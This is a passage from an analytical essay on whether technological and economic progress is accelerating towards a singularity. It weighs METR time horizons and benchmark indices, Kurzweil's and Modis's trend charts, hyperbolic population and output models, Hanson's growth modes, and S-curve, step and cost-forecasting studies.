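METR's task set combines very short software actions with much longer tasks. A long task resembles a series of short ones that must all succeed. If it has 30 steps, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 97% raises the rate for the whole task from 21% to 40%, and raising it to 99% gives 74%. The same improvement per step therefore raises success more on long tasks than on short ones. If models improve steadily, their overall score climbs slowly while they are mastering the short actions and faster once they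 reach the long tasks. Lewis finds an upward bend when models pass about 25% of the task set, roughly where the short actions end.

He also explains a paradox in METR's results this way. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated time horizon by about a quarter. METR fits a single curve to short and long tasks, and without the failures on short tasks the curve is steeper and falls to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

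Something similar may have happened to the ECI. From 2024 onwards, many new benchmarks tested maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, and on average they separated models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks did. They arrived at about the same time as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are especially good at such tests. Both measures could have bent upwards because the tests changed at the same time as the models.

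Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this suspicion some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon, but none in WeirdML V2, a benchmark that requires models to write working code. Lewis notes that WeirdML is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, so his explanation predicts no acceleration there. Epoch AI suggests another explanation, that recent training has not focused on WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. Both explanations fit the data, and Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive.

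### What survives a change of scale

Changing the scale doesn't change the order of the models, as long as larger values stay larger. If the change is smooth, it can create or hide a gradual bend in the trend, but not a sudden change in speed. If A is the value on the old scale and B = g(A) is the value on the new one, the speed on the new scale is B′ = g′(A) × A′, and g′(A) is the same just before and just after any given moment. So if A suddenly starts rising twice as fast, B does too, on the same day. Lewis's explanation of the 2024 acceleration therefore works only if the scale itself isn't smooth, and he places the break where the old tests meet the new ones.

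Changing the measure also usually preserves a finite-time singularity. Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. Similar measures either both become infinite at the same date or both stay finite, so the previous section's test, which adds up the time needed to reach infinity, gives the same result for each. For example, at t = 9 the hyperbola 1/(1 − t/10) equals 10 and its base-10 logarithm equals 1. At t = 9.99999 they equal a million and 6, and both become infinite at t = 10. However, changing the measure can remove super-exponential growth, since the logarithm of a doubly exponential curve is an ordinary exponential.

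Another flaw in the argument from acceleration to a singularity is that whether progress accelerates can depend on how it is measured. If a quantity t grows linearly, 2^t accelerates forever, but measuring 2^t instead of t doesn't bring a singularity any closer.

### When only the measure becomes infinite

Similarity fails when one measure has a ceiling and the other doesn't. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a machine runs before something goes wrong. Suppose a machine does one job an hour and gets 90% of its jobs right, and this share rises by one percentage point a year.

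| Year | Jobs done correctly | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 hours |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The mean time between failures is 10/(1 − t/10) hours, so it follows the same hyperbola and has a singularity after ten years. Over the same period, reliability rises in a straight line and stops at 100%. The singularity is the point at which the machine stops making mistakes, and nothing physical becomes infinite there.

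Ord borrows the term "coordinate singularity" from physics. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, the equations become infinite at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity was an artefact of the coordinates. The equations also become infinite at the black hole's centre, and no change of coordinates removes that infinity.

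METR's time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. Ord interprets an infinite horizon as perfect reliability, at any length, on the kinds of task in the test. Kwa and colleagues themselves warn that it would not mean an arbitrarily capable AI. Taken literally, the definition requires even less. An AI that succeeded at 60% of tasks of every length would never fall to 50%, so it would have an infinite 50% horizon while failing two tasks in five. (METR's fitted curve can't represent this case, because it always falls towards zero as tasks get longer.)

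An infinite horizon is even easier to reach under another definition. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the length of the longest tasks that an AI completes more reliably than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. It would become infinite as soon as AI was more reliable than the testers at every task length, even if both usually failed the longest tasks.

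*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* argues that a truly infinite horizon is impossible if there is any chance of an error that the AI can't recover from. For example, if that chance is a constant one in 10,000 per hour of work, the probability of finishing falls to 50% after about 6,900 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

Ord points out that METR's tasks don't test some important skills, such as continuing to learn from experience, learning from a few examples and being creative. Even an AI with an infinite horizon might lack these skills. Another AI might also solve much harder computer tasks with far less computing power. Ord also doesn't expect a longer horizon to shorten the generation time rapidly, because the horizon measures duration rather than speed.

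### Measures with practical consequences

One reply is that some scales are less arbitrary because people already use them to make decisions. Employers pay for labour by the hour, customers care what a task costs, and a company whose revenue doubles has twice as much money coming in. If that revenue accelerates, the acceleration is not an artefact of an invented index. Lewis partly accepts this and considers economic measures the least bad available.

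But more than one scale can reflect practical consequences, because users can need different things from the same technology. Suppose the cost of a task falls from $8 to $4, $2 and $1 in successive years. A firm with a fixed number of tasks saves an additional $4 per task in the first year, then $2, then $1, so its gains are slowing. If a firm has a fixed budget instead, it can do twice as many tasks each year, so its gains are accelerating.

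Success rates raise a similar problem. Lewis observes that for an autopilot, only the last fraction of a percent of reliability may matter, because a less reliable one is useless. A tool for making scientific breakthroughs could be transformative even if it succeeded only occasionally, and further gains in reliability would matter much less.

Measured capability is also only loosely related to practical results. Lewis notes that time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and early 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, with many caveats. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None of the models, including the two that ranked highest on the ECI, met its standard for an employee. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of capability, because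 it depends partly on subsidised prices and on AI companies financing one another's purchases.

Acceleration in revenue or in the number of tasks a dollar buys is real, but it doesn't establish that capability is accelerating. Generation time is one of the most useful quantities for the argument about self-improvement because it is measured in days or months, which don't change with the scale used for capability.

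## Does history show one accelerating curve or a sequence of growth modes?

Kurzweil based his case for acceleration on history, starting with computers. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 machines, from the tabulators of the 1890 US census to personal computers. The points curve upwards even on a logarithmic scale. He found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

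He took this for doubly exponential growth, driven by ever more spending on computers. The formula he fitted to the twentieth century is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The relative growth rate in this formula rises by 1.2% a year, which shortens the doubling time from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000.

The forecast has not held up well. For late 2022, the formula gives roughly 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale that October for about $1,600, performs about 8 × 10^13 standard calculations per second, so $1,000 bought about 1/200 of the predicted amount. Even with the faster, less precise arithmetic that AI programs use, it bought only about a tenth.

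Kurzweil also claimed, more broadly, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate doubles every ten years, total progress follows an ordinary exponential curve, though he added that the acceleration is itself speeding up. This claim is much harder to check than the one about computers because there is no unit for measuring overall progress.

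Kurzweil built his smooth curves out of S-curves. In his account, each method of computing improves exponentially until it runs out of potential, and then another takes over. Integrated circuits were the fifth such method, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. He expected their progress to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. He and his critics therefore agree that individual technologies level off, but disagree about whether successors will keep arriving in time.

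The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil answered in *One Half an Argument* that adding more machines only made the trend clearer, and that no device from 1901 could compete with one from 2001. This shows that computers improved, which nobody doubted, but it doesn't show whether their growth rate kept rising.

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes growth rates that stay finite but are so extreme that the changes will "appear to rupture the fabric of human history". The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, considers equations that do reach infinity. Kurzweil set them aside because matter and energy seem to be finite, which makes infinite knowledge hard to imagine, and because he thought a double exponential matched the data.

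### Is innovation already slowing?

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis collected some of the data that Kurzweil used, but he drew the opposite conclusion. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argued that every exponential in nature is the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil had argued that a new S-curve replaces the old one, and Modis replied that the succession itself traces a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

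Modis also estimated how much growth is left. When an S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the exponential that matched its early growth is 15% above it, and people can tell the two apart. Modis thought that a process begins to affect society seriously at about this stage, and that a sevenfold to fourteenfold increase then remains. The 15% gap is arithmetic, but placing serious social effects at this stage is a judgement. Nobody can work out the height of the ceiling from the data until the curve begins to bend.

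Modis's own fits illustrate the problem. An S-curve fitted to world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off below 10 billion, while one fitted to population from the year 0 to 2000 levels off at 1.75 trillion, around the year 2700. He also forecast too little growth in internet use. In 2005 he put the ceiling for the United States at 72% of the population and expected a third of people outside the US and the European Union to be online ten years later. More than nine in ten Americans now use the internet, and the International Telecommunication Union put the world figure at about two thirds in 2024. Modis had allowed for another wave of growth in poorer countries, but only after a lull of about a decade.

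In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner looked for a slowdown in innovation. He took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number per year by world population. He reasoned that if technology had no limit, innovations per person should keep rising, because people would have more and more technology to build on. Instead, his fitted curve peaks in 1873 and then falls. He concluded that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038.

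Those percentages depend on Huebner's choice of a bell-shaped curve, which always implies a limit. He acknowledged that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but population grew even faster. Total innovation can keep accelerating while the average person contributes less, so his data don't contradict the claim that overall progress is accelerating, though they do weaken the idea that better technology makes each inventor steadily more productive. Huebner thought the cause might be the limits of the human brain, and he listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that could reverse the decline.

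Dividing by the whole world's population is also questionable. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, objected that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of that population. Huebner had partly anticipated this objection by also counting patents issued to US residents per head of the US population. That rate peaked in 1916. According to Reason (2005), it had halved by 1985 and recovered to three quarters of its peak by 1999.

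John Smart, a futurist who runs the website Acceleration Watch, rechecked the patent figures and found that patents per head were already back to 95% of their peak. A commenter quotes his review in the MetaFilter thread *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, posted by stbalbach. Smart also argued that more and more innovation takes place inside machines and software, where people who compile lists of innovations don't notice it. By 2019, US residents were receiving about 500 patents per million people, well above the peak of under 400 on Huebner's chart. This refutes Huebner's patent trend, but it doesn't show that inventors have become more productive, because patent counts also depend on the law and on company strategy.

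### Milestones that crowd towards the present

Kurzweil's most famous chart plots major events in biological and technological history on logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. The points fall close to a straight line from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, so the gap between events is roughly proportional to how long ago they happened.

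Taken literally, that pattern is a hyperbola that becomes infinite at the present. The journalist Kevin Drum extended the line to the right and asked, in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), why the singularity hadn't already happened. Kurzweil replied by e-mail that extending a line on this type of chart isn't valid.

The writer Kevin Kelly turned Drum's joke into a general objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have pointed to a singularity that year. Switching to an ordinary scale doesn't help, because an exponential looks nearly vertical at its right-hand end wherever the chart stops. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere but replied that its consequences differ. When the internet's predecessor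 grew from 10,000 to 20,000 computers, only a few thousand scientists cared, but going from 10 million to 20 million changed the world. He said the milestone charts show only that progress has accelerated.

Kelly is right about exponentials, but a true hyperbola reaches infinity at a fixed date. If the gaps between events were shrinking towards 2045, Franklin would have seen his line flatten out near 1800, because 2045 was still 245 years away. Such extrapolations have also not always pointed to the forecaster's own time. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recount how the historian Henry Adams used the doubling of coal output in the 1900s to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

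The argument about Franklin works only if his list would have differed from a modern one, and it probably would have. Modis acknowledged that his own data might favor recent events, because people remember them better. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet. Suppose that important events happen at a constant rate, but that a list-maker includes only a tenth as many per century at ten times the distance. The list would then contain as many events from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, and so on. It would form the same straight line on Kurzweil's chart even though the rate of important events had not increased.

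Modis combined the lists into 28 milestones, which follow this pattern closely. Each tenfold step between 10 billion and 100 years ago contains two to four of them. Progress along a hyperbola ending near 2000 would produce such a list, but so would people's tendency to remember less about the more distant past. The sources were also weak. One list was a biology professor's class assignment, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses.

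His milestones did yield one testable forecast. If each milestone brings roughly twice as much change as the one before and lasts half as long, the next five should have come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change by 2023. No list has five events from those years that rank with the internet or the Industrial Revolution, so this hyperbolic forecast has failed. Modis's alternative, a bell-shaped curve for the change each milestone brings, puts the next one in 2033 and the following one in 2078. If AI already counts as a milestone, it came earlier than this curve predicts, but whether it counts depends on who compiles the list.

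When Kelly reissued his essay in 2026, a reader objected that what matters is whether new forms of organisation appear, not how fast anything grows. Kelly conceded that he had conflated a transition to new forms of organisation with an intelligence explosion, and wrote that such a transition could come "any day now".

### Population followed a hyperbola until the 1960s

People are easier to count than milestones. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They fitted two thousand years of population estimates with

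N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t the year. This is almost exactly the hyperbola of the earlier sections. Their explanation was that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming nature. They gave the date a margin of five and a half years. The day itself passed last month, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

Kremer supplied an economic mechanism in 1993. As Sandberg sets out the model, output depends on technology A and population L:

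Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1.

Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the population less than doubles output, as expected when land is fixed. Kremer then assumed that population always grows until output per person falls to subsistence level. This makes population proportional to A^((1−α)/α), so it can rise only when technology does. He also assumed that technology grows at a relative rate BL, since more people have more ideas. Population then grows at a relative rate of (1−α)/α × BL. Because this rate is proportional to population itself, population follows a hyperbola.

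Kremer tested this in two ways. Using estimates that go back a million years, he found that population had generally grown faster when it was larger, up to the 1960s. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more technology, the largest regions should have advanced the furthest by 1500, and they had. Europe, Asia and Africa together ranked first, with about five people per square kilometre, followed by the Americas with about 0.4 and Australia with 0.03. Tasmania had simpler tools than the mainland, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The ranking fits the theory well, but it contains only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals that people could domesticate.

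The table below compares von Foerster's curve with actual growth. The population figures up to 1900 come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), one of Kremer's main sources.

| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per year on the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 0.04% |
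| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| 1000–1700 | 265 to 610 | 0.12% | 0.16% |
| 1700–1900 | 610 to 1,625 | 0.49% | 0.47% |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 to 3,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 1960–2020 | 3,000 to 7,800 | 1.6% | 3.8% |

The hyperbola fits world population remarkably well from 1700 to 1960. Relative growth peaked in 1963, according to the US Census Bureau figures that Huebner cites, and by the late 1970s it was lower than the hyperbola's. Population was still above the curve in 1990, at 5.3 billion compared with 5.0 billion, but fell below it a few years later.

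Population growth slowed because birth rates fell. Kremer's model depends on people having more children as their incomes rise, but beyond a certain level of income they had fewer. Modis attributes the decline to rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than have children. Sandberg reports systems theorist Francis Heylighen's suggestion that parents switched from having many children to investing more in each one. Technology could then keep accelerating without faster population growth, because better-educated people contribute more ideas.

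### Output and the role of chance

If the feedback now runs through wealth instead of population, we should follow world output. The economist David Roodman modeled it in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), using estimates of gross world product going back to 10,000 BC. In his model, chance events such as a plague or a lucky invention affect all later growth, whereas earlier models treated growth as a smooth curve with errors scattered around it.

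Apart from these shocks and a small correction term, output Y in his model grows at a relative rate proportional to Y^B. Fitted to the data, B is about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. This means r = 1.55 in the power law of the second section, well above the boundary of 1. Roodman then simulated many possible futures from 2019. Half of the paths reached infinity by 2047. Some paths did so within about 15 years, and others only in the second half of the century. He did not expect infinite output, but took the result as a sign that growth like that of the past is unstable and unlikely to settle into a steady rate.

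Recent growth fits a hyperbolic curve poorly. Without the shocks, the curve reaches infinity after 1/(B × g) years, where g is the current relative growth rate. Reaching infinity 28 years after 2019 would require a starting growth rate of about 6.5% a year, roughly twice the actual rate. Starting from 3% moves the date to about 2080. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973 but by only about 3% a year over the next quarter-century, when the economy was much larger. If growth had been hyperbolic until then, this slowdown was either a long run of bad luck or the end of the pattern.

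### Hanson's three modes

Robin Hanson, the economist who had commented on Yudkowsky's post, interprets the same history as a sequence of distinct growth modes. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted three exponentials to two million years of world output.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 224,000 years | |
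| Farming | About 900 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | About 15 years (6 in his original fit) | About 60-fold (about 140 in the original fit) |

Growth within each mode is steady, and almost all the acceleration takes place between modes. Farming replaced hunting abruptly. Industry took over more gradually, which Hanson attributes to industry complementing farming instead of replacing it. If an industrial economy that doubled every 15 years had simply grown alongside a farming economy that doubled every 900, industry's share of output would have risen from 10% to 90% in about a century. The actual transition took about twice as long.

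Each completed mode multiplied output by a few hundred before the next one took over, and industry has now gone through a similar number of doublings. Hanson inferred, "weakly" in his own word, that another mode might appear within a century. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* quotes his later estimate: if growth again sped up by a factor of 60 to 250, output would double in somewhere from a week to a month. With a transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 actually gives three months and three weeks. A week to a month fits the six-year doubling time of his original paper.)

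That essay questions whether the speed-up would be so large. One of its objections is that repeated speed-ups of the same size would lead to a singularity. If each mode lasts eight doublings and is a hundred times faster than the last, an industrial mode with a 15-year doubling time lasts 120 years, the next mode 14 months, and the one after that four days. All later modes together take less than an hour and a half, so infinitely many modes fit into just over 121 years. This satisfies Ord's condition on generation times, with each mode counted as a round. A sequence of growth modes can therefore lead to a finite-time singularity even though growth within each mode is only exponential.

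Foresight Institute's essay instead assumes that the jumps in growth rate shrink, from a factor of 250 to 60 and then to 15 at the next transition. The economy would then double about once a year, and growth would stop accelerating once the factor fell to 1. Both extrapolations rest on two past transitions, far too few to tell whether the jumps are constant or shrinking.

### What the ancient figures can support

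Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford University, challenged the single hyperbola in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He objected mainly to the data. Population figures for most of the farming era are little better than guesses, and output figures for the same period are mostly those guesses multiplied by an assumed income per person. Roodman's and Hanson's series therefore don't independently confirm Kremer's.

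Garfinkel argued that even if the figures are right, the Industrial Revolution accounts for most of the apparent hyperbola. The population table supports this. On the hyperbola, growth would speed up eightfold between 5000 BC and 1700, from 0.02% to 0.16% a year, but the estimates fluctuate between 0.04% and 0.12%. They average 0.07% over the whole period, a doubling about every 970 years, which is close to Hanson's farming mode. Garfinkel concluded that the data fit a single great transition at least as well as continuous acceleration, and that history alone gives little reason to expect another acceleration this century.

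But the same uncertainty weakens his alternative. The US Census Bureau's collection of historical estimates puts world population in 5000 BC at anywhere from 5 million to 20 million. If it was 20 million, growth to 50 million by 1000 BC averaged 0.02% a year, the same rate the hyperbola requires. Estimates for the year 1 range from 170 million to 400 million, so growth from then until 1700 could have been anywhere from 0.02% to 0.07% a year. Errors this large can make growth in the farming era look steady when it wasn't, or hide a growth rate that really was steady.

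Defenders of the hyperbola also reply that shocks can hide a trend for a very long time. The slow first millennium, for example, included the collapse of the Han and western Roman empires and the plague of Justinian. Roodman's model allows for this, but a model in which bad luck can explain a thousand flat years is also harder to refute. Defenders can also argue that the hyperbola is simpler, because it needs only one mechanism, while three exponentials each need their own growth rate and starting date. A model with more adjustable numbers will fit better even if it is wrong, so any particular version of it should start with a lower probability. This counts against Hanson's exact modes, but much less against the looser claim that a few large shifts produced most of the acceleration.

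Some conclusions hold despite all these errors. A single exponential cannot describe the whole of human history, because output grew by about 0.0003% a year in Hanson's hunting mode and grows by about 3% today. No plausible error in the population estimate for 5000 BC could explain a ten-thousandfold difference. The data also show that population stopped following its hyperbola more than half a century ago, and that the growth rate of output has not risen since. But they cannot distinguish a hyperbola with large shocks from a few exponential modes with gradual transitions.

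Better ancient figures would help with that, but they might not be enough to predict what comes next. Sandberg describes a model by the political scientist Rein Taagepera in which population, technology and natural resources affect one another. Growth is hyperbolic as long as population is small and resources are plentiful, but three different outcomes can follow. If resources run out first, population levels off and probably declines. If people learn to recycle in time, hyperbolic growth continues until some other limit takes effect. If population becomes large while resources remain, its growth becomes doubly exponential.

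## Do individual technologies advance by S-curves or by steps?

Population and world output are totals that reflect the combined effect of thousands of technologies. The argument for a chain of S-curves is about individual technologies, each of which supposedly slows down eventually.

We should expect the slowdown because engineers make the easy and obvious improvements first, so later ones take more work and gain less. Physics often limits performance too. An electric lamp can turn a watt of power into at most 683 lumens of light, and only if all the light is one shade of green. A filament bulb produces about 15 lumens per watt because most of the power becomes heat, and improving the filament won't bring it close to the limit. Progress can also stop well below any physical limit because customers no longer want to pay for more.

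Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularized the idea among managers with *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He warned that a company at the top of its curve tends to keep refining the old technology while an outsider works on a new one that still performs worse but has more room to improve. Foster plotted performance against research effort, whereas most later writers plot it against time. If a company keeps doubling its research budget, a technology that is flattening on Foster's chart may still be improving steadily over time.

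Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School described in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) how a technology that starts out worse survives long enough to replace the established one. In 1981 a typical 5.25-inch disk drive stored 10 megabytes, compared with 60 for an 8-inch drive, and cost four times as much per megabyte. Minicomputer makers had no use for it, but desktop computer makers bought it because it was small, and their orders paid for improvements until it was good enough for minicomputers as well.

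Christensen's *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992) had also challenged the S-curve by showing that the performance of disk-drive components levelled off at different points in different companies. Some firms improved a component much further after others had given up on it. A curve may therefore flatten because managers expect it to and move their engineers elsewhere.

### The airspeed record

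The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the airspeed record as an example of technologies replacing one another, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on the aircraft's speed to compress the incoming air. These are some of the official records for crewed aircraft that take off under their own power.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed |
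|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Propeller | 41 km/h |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Propeller | 429 km/h |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Propeller | 709 km/h |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Propeller | 755 km/h |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 km/h |
| 1955 | F-100C Super Sabre | Turbojet | 1,323 km/h |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet | 1,822 km/h |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet, partly working as a ramjet | 3,332 km/h |
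| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet, partly working as a ramjet | 3,530 km/h |

Propeller aircraft fit the theory well. The tips of a propeller move faster than the aircraft, and they lose efficiency as they approach the speed of sound. In 2017 a modified P-51 fighter reached 855 km/h in level flight, only 13% faster than the Messerschmitt of 1939.

The later curves are less tidy. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* found only one sudden jump worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The record had risen by an average of 26 km/h a year up to 1955, and the Fairey Delta 2 then added 19 years' worth at once. From 1955 to 1965 it rose by an average of 208 km/h a year. But the Delta 2 had a turbojet, like the aircraft whose record it broke. The switch from propellers to jets, where a new curve should begin, added 221 km/h in six and a half years, not much more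 than the 170 or so expected from the old average. The ramjet stage is also partly a matter of labelling, because the SR-71's engines were turbojets that behaved somewhat like ramjets at high speed, when they sent some of their air around the later stages of the compressor.

The SR-71's speed record has stood for fifty years. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to a lack of economic and regulatory will to build anything better. Other aircraft support that explanation, because they show that much higher speeds were physically possible. An X-15 rocket plane, released from a bomber in mid-air, had already flown at 7,274 km/h in 1967, and an uncrewed NASA aircraft reached 10,870 km/h in 2004. But satellites could do much of the SR-71's work as a spy plane, and the US Air Force retired it for good in 1998. The fastest passenger flights are also slower than they were, since nothing has replaced Concorde,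 which cruised at about twice the speed of sound until 2003.

A successor may be on its way. Trevithick (2026), in *High-Speed Aircraft Startup Hermeus Joins Forces With Northrop Grumman*, reports that Hermeus flew an uncrewed jet faster than sound in May 2026. Its next version is supposed to pass twice the speed of sound, and the final goal is hypersonic flight, usually defined as five times the speed of sound. The company has not yet matched the SR-71, which flew at more than three times the speed of sound in 1976. An engineer in the 1960s could perhaps have worked out roughly where jet engines would reach their limit, but not from an S-curve whether anyone would pay for what came next, because that depended on budgets.

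### Tests across many technologies

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis used the histories of 14 technologies in four markets to test whether performance follows a single S-curve. For most of the technologies, it instead stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, and the largest jumps tended to follow the longest flat periods.

With two colleagues, they then turned this finding into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, described in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012). One part estimates the size of a technology's next improvement, and the other estimates how long it will take to arrive. Because each technology has had only a few steps, the model also uses data from the others. Dividing the average step by the average wait gives a long-run growth rate. Filament bulbs improved by about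 12% once every 20 years, and magnetic storage by about 42% every 15 months.

The researchers used 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries. They withheld the last five years of each technology's history and tested how well Step And Wait and eight rival models predicted them. The table omits one rival, a regression that needs extra information such as the number of competing technologies.

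| Model | Path it assumes | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | Irregular steps | 0.20 |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 |
| Gupta | Irregular steps | 0.26 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 |
| Tobit II | Irregular steps | 0.41 |
| Exponential | Constant relative growth | 0.45 |

The errors are in natural logarithms, so 0.20 means a forecast is off by about 22% and 0.45 means it is off by about 57%. Surprisingly, predicting no change came second, ahead of every S-curve and the exponential.

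That result reflects the five-year forecast period as much as it reflects how technology advances. If improvements arrive every four or five years, a forecast of no change will often be nearly right over five years and far off over thirty. The choice of data also favours steps, because Sood and colleagues followed the best product on sale. A laboratory could improve a screen every month and the chart would still be flat until the next model reached the shops. They acknowledge that their model allows for no small gains between steps. When they gave the models the extra information, the median error of Step And Wait fell to 0.13, and the next best was 0.30. But when they measured error as a percentage of each technology's level, Step And Wait only tied with the exponential and two of the S-curves.

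The study also casts doubt on the management story in which a new technology overtakes an old one once and for good. Liquid-crystal monitors first passed cathode-ray monitors in resolution in 1996, but cathode-ray monitors regained the lead for a few years before losing it permanently in 2001. Sony had kept investing in cathode-ray screens, and in 2006 it had to turn to Samsung for a joint venture to make liquid-crystal ones.

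Technologies introduced later tended to improve faster, with a correlation of over 0.6 between date of introduction and the logarithm of the growth rate. This may reflect differences between markets rather than acceleration, because growth rates cluster by market and the sample includes old lighting technologies and new data networks. The pattern disappears within computer storage, where magnetic storage, introduced in 1937, improved faster than any of the four newer technologies.

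### Steady improvement in costs

Research on costs has found a different pattern. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected the unit costs of 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer memory, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each past date, they fitted six formulas to the data available by then and compared the forecasts with later costs. Two formulas did well, with Wright's law slightly more accurate than Moore's law. Under Moore's law, as they generalise it, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, first proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles.

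The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially as well. If total production doubles every two years and cost halves every six, each halving of cost takes three doublings of production. Cost therefore falls by about 21% per doubling, and both laws describe the same history.

Wright's law and an exponential trend would give different forecasts if demand levelled off. With constant annual output, each doubling of total production takes twice as long as the last, so under Wright's law the cost would fall more slowly each year. On a plot of cost against time, the technology would seem to be reaching its limits, even if the slowdown came only from demand. Nagy and colleagues could not really test this, because annual production rarely fell much in their data. They also didn't include an S-curve among the six formulas, so their results show that exponentials forecast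 costs fairly well, but not whether S-curves would have done better.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, allowed for luck. In their model,

log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + μ + noise,

where μ is the technology's own trend, which is negative if its cost is falling. A lucky or unlucky year shifts all later costs too, so forecasts get less certain the further ahead they look. Tested on 53 technologies, the model predicted quite well how large its own errors would be. Trends did sometimes change, but not so often or so sharply that forecasting became useless. The speeds varied enormously. The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year and that of a gas cooker by about 1%.

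Farmer and Lafond selected the 53 technologies from an initial 66 by dropping 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. Coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, after adjusting for inflation. Many of the series are only 15 or 20 years long, and the early part of an S-curve can look exponential for longer than that.

Still, their model helps explain how one group of researchers can see steps where another sees a steady trend. For solar panels, the trend μ is about −0.10 a year and the noise is typically about 0.15. In a single year the noise is larger than the trend, so a price rise is not unusual. Over 25 years the trend adds up to −2.5, while independent shocks partly cancel and typically add up to only 0.75. A staircase with irregular steps can therefore follow an exponential over the long run. Unlike an S-curve, neither pattern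 has a ceiling.

### Moore's law as a chain of technologies

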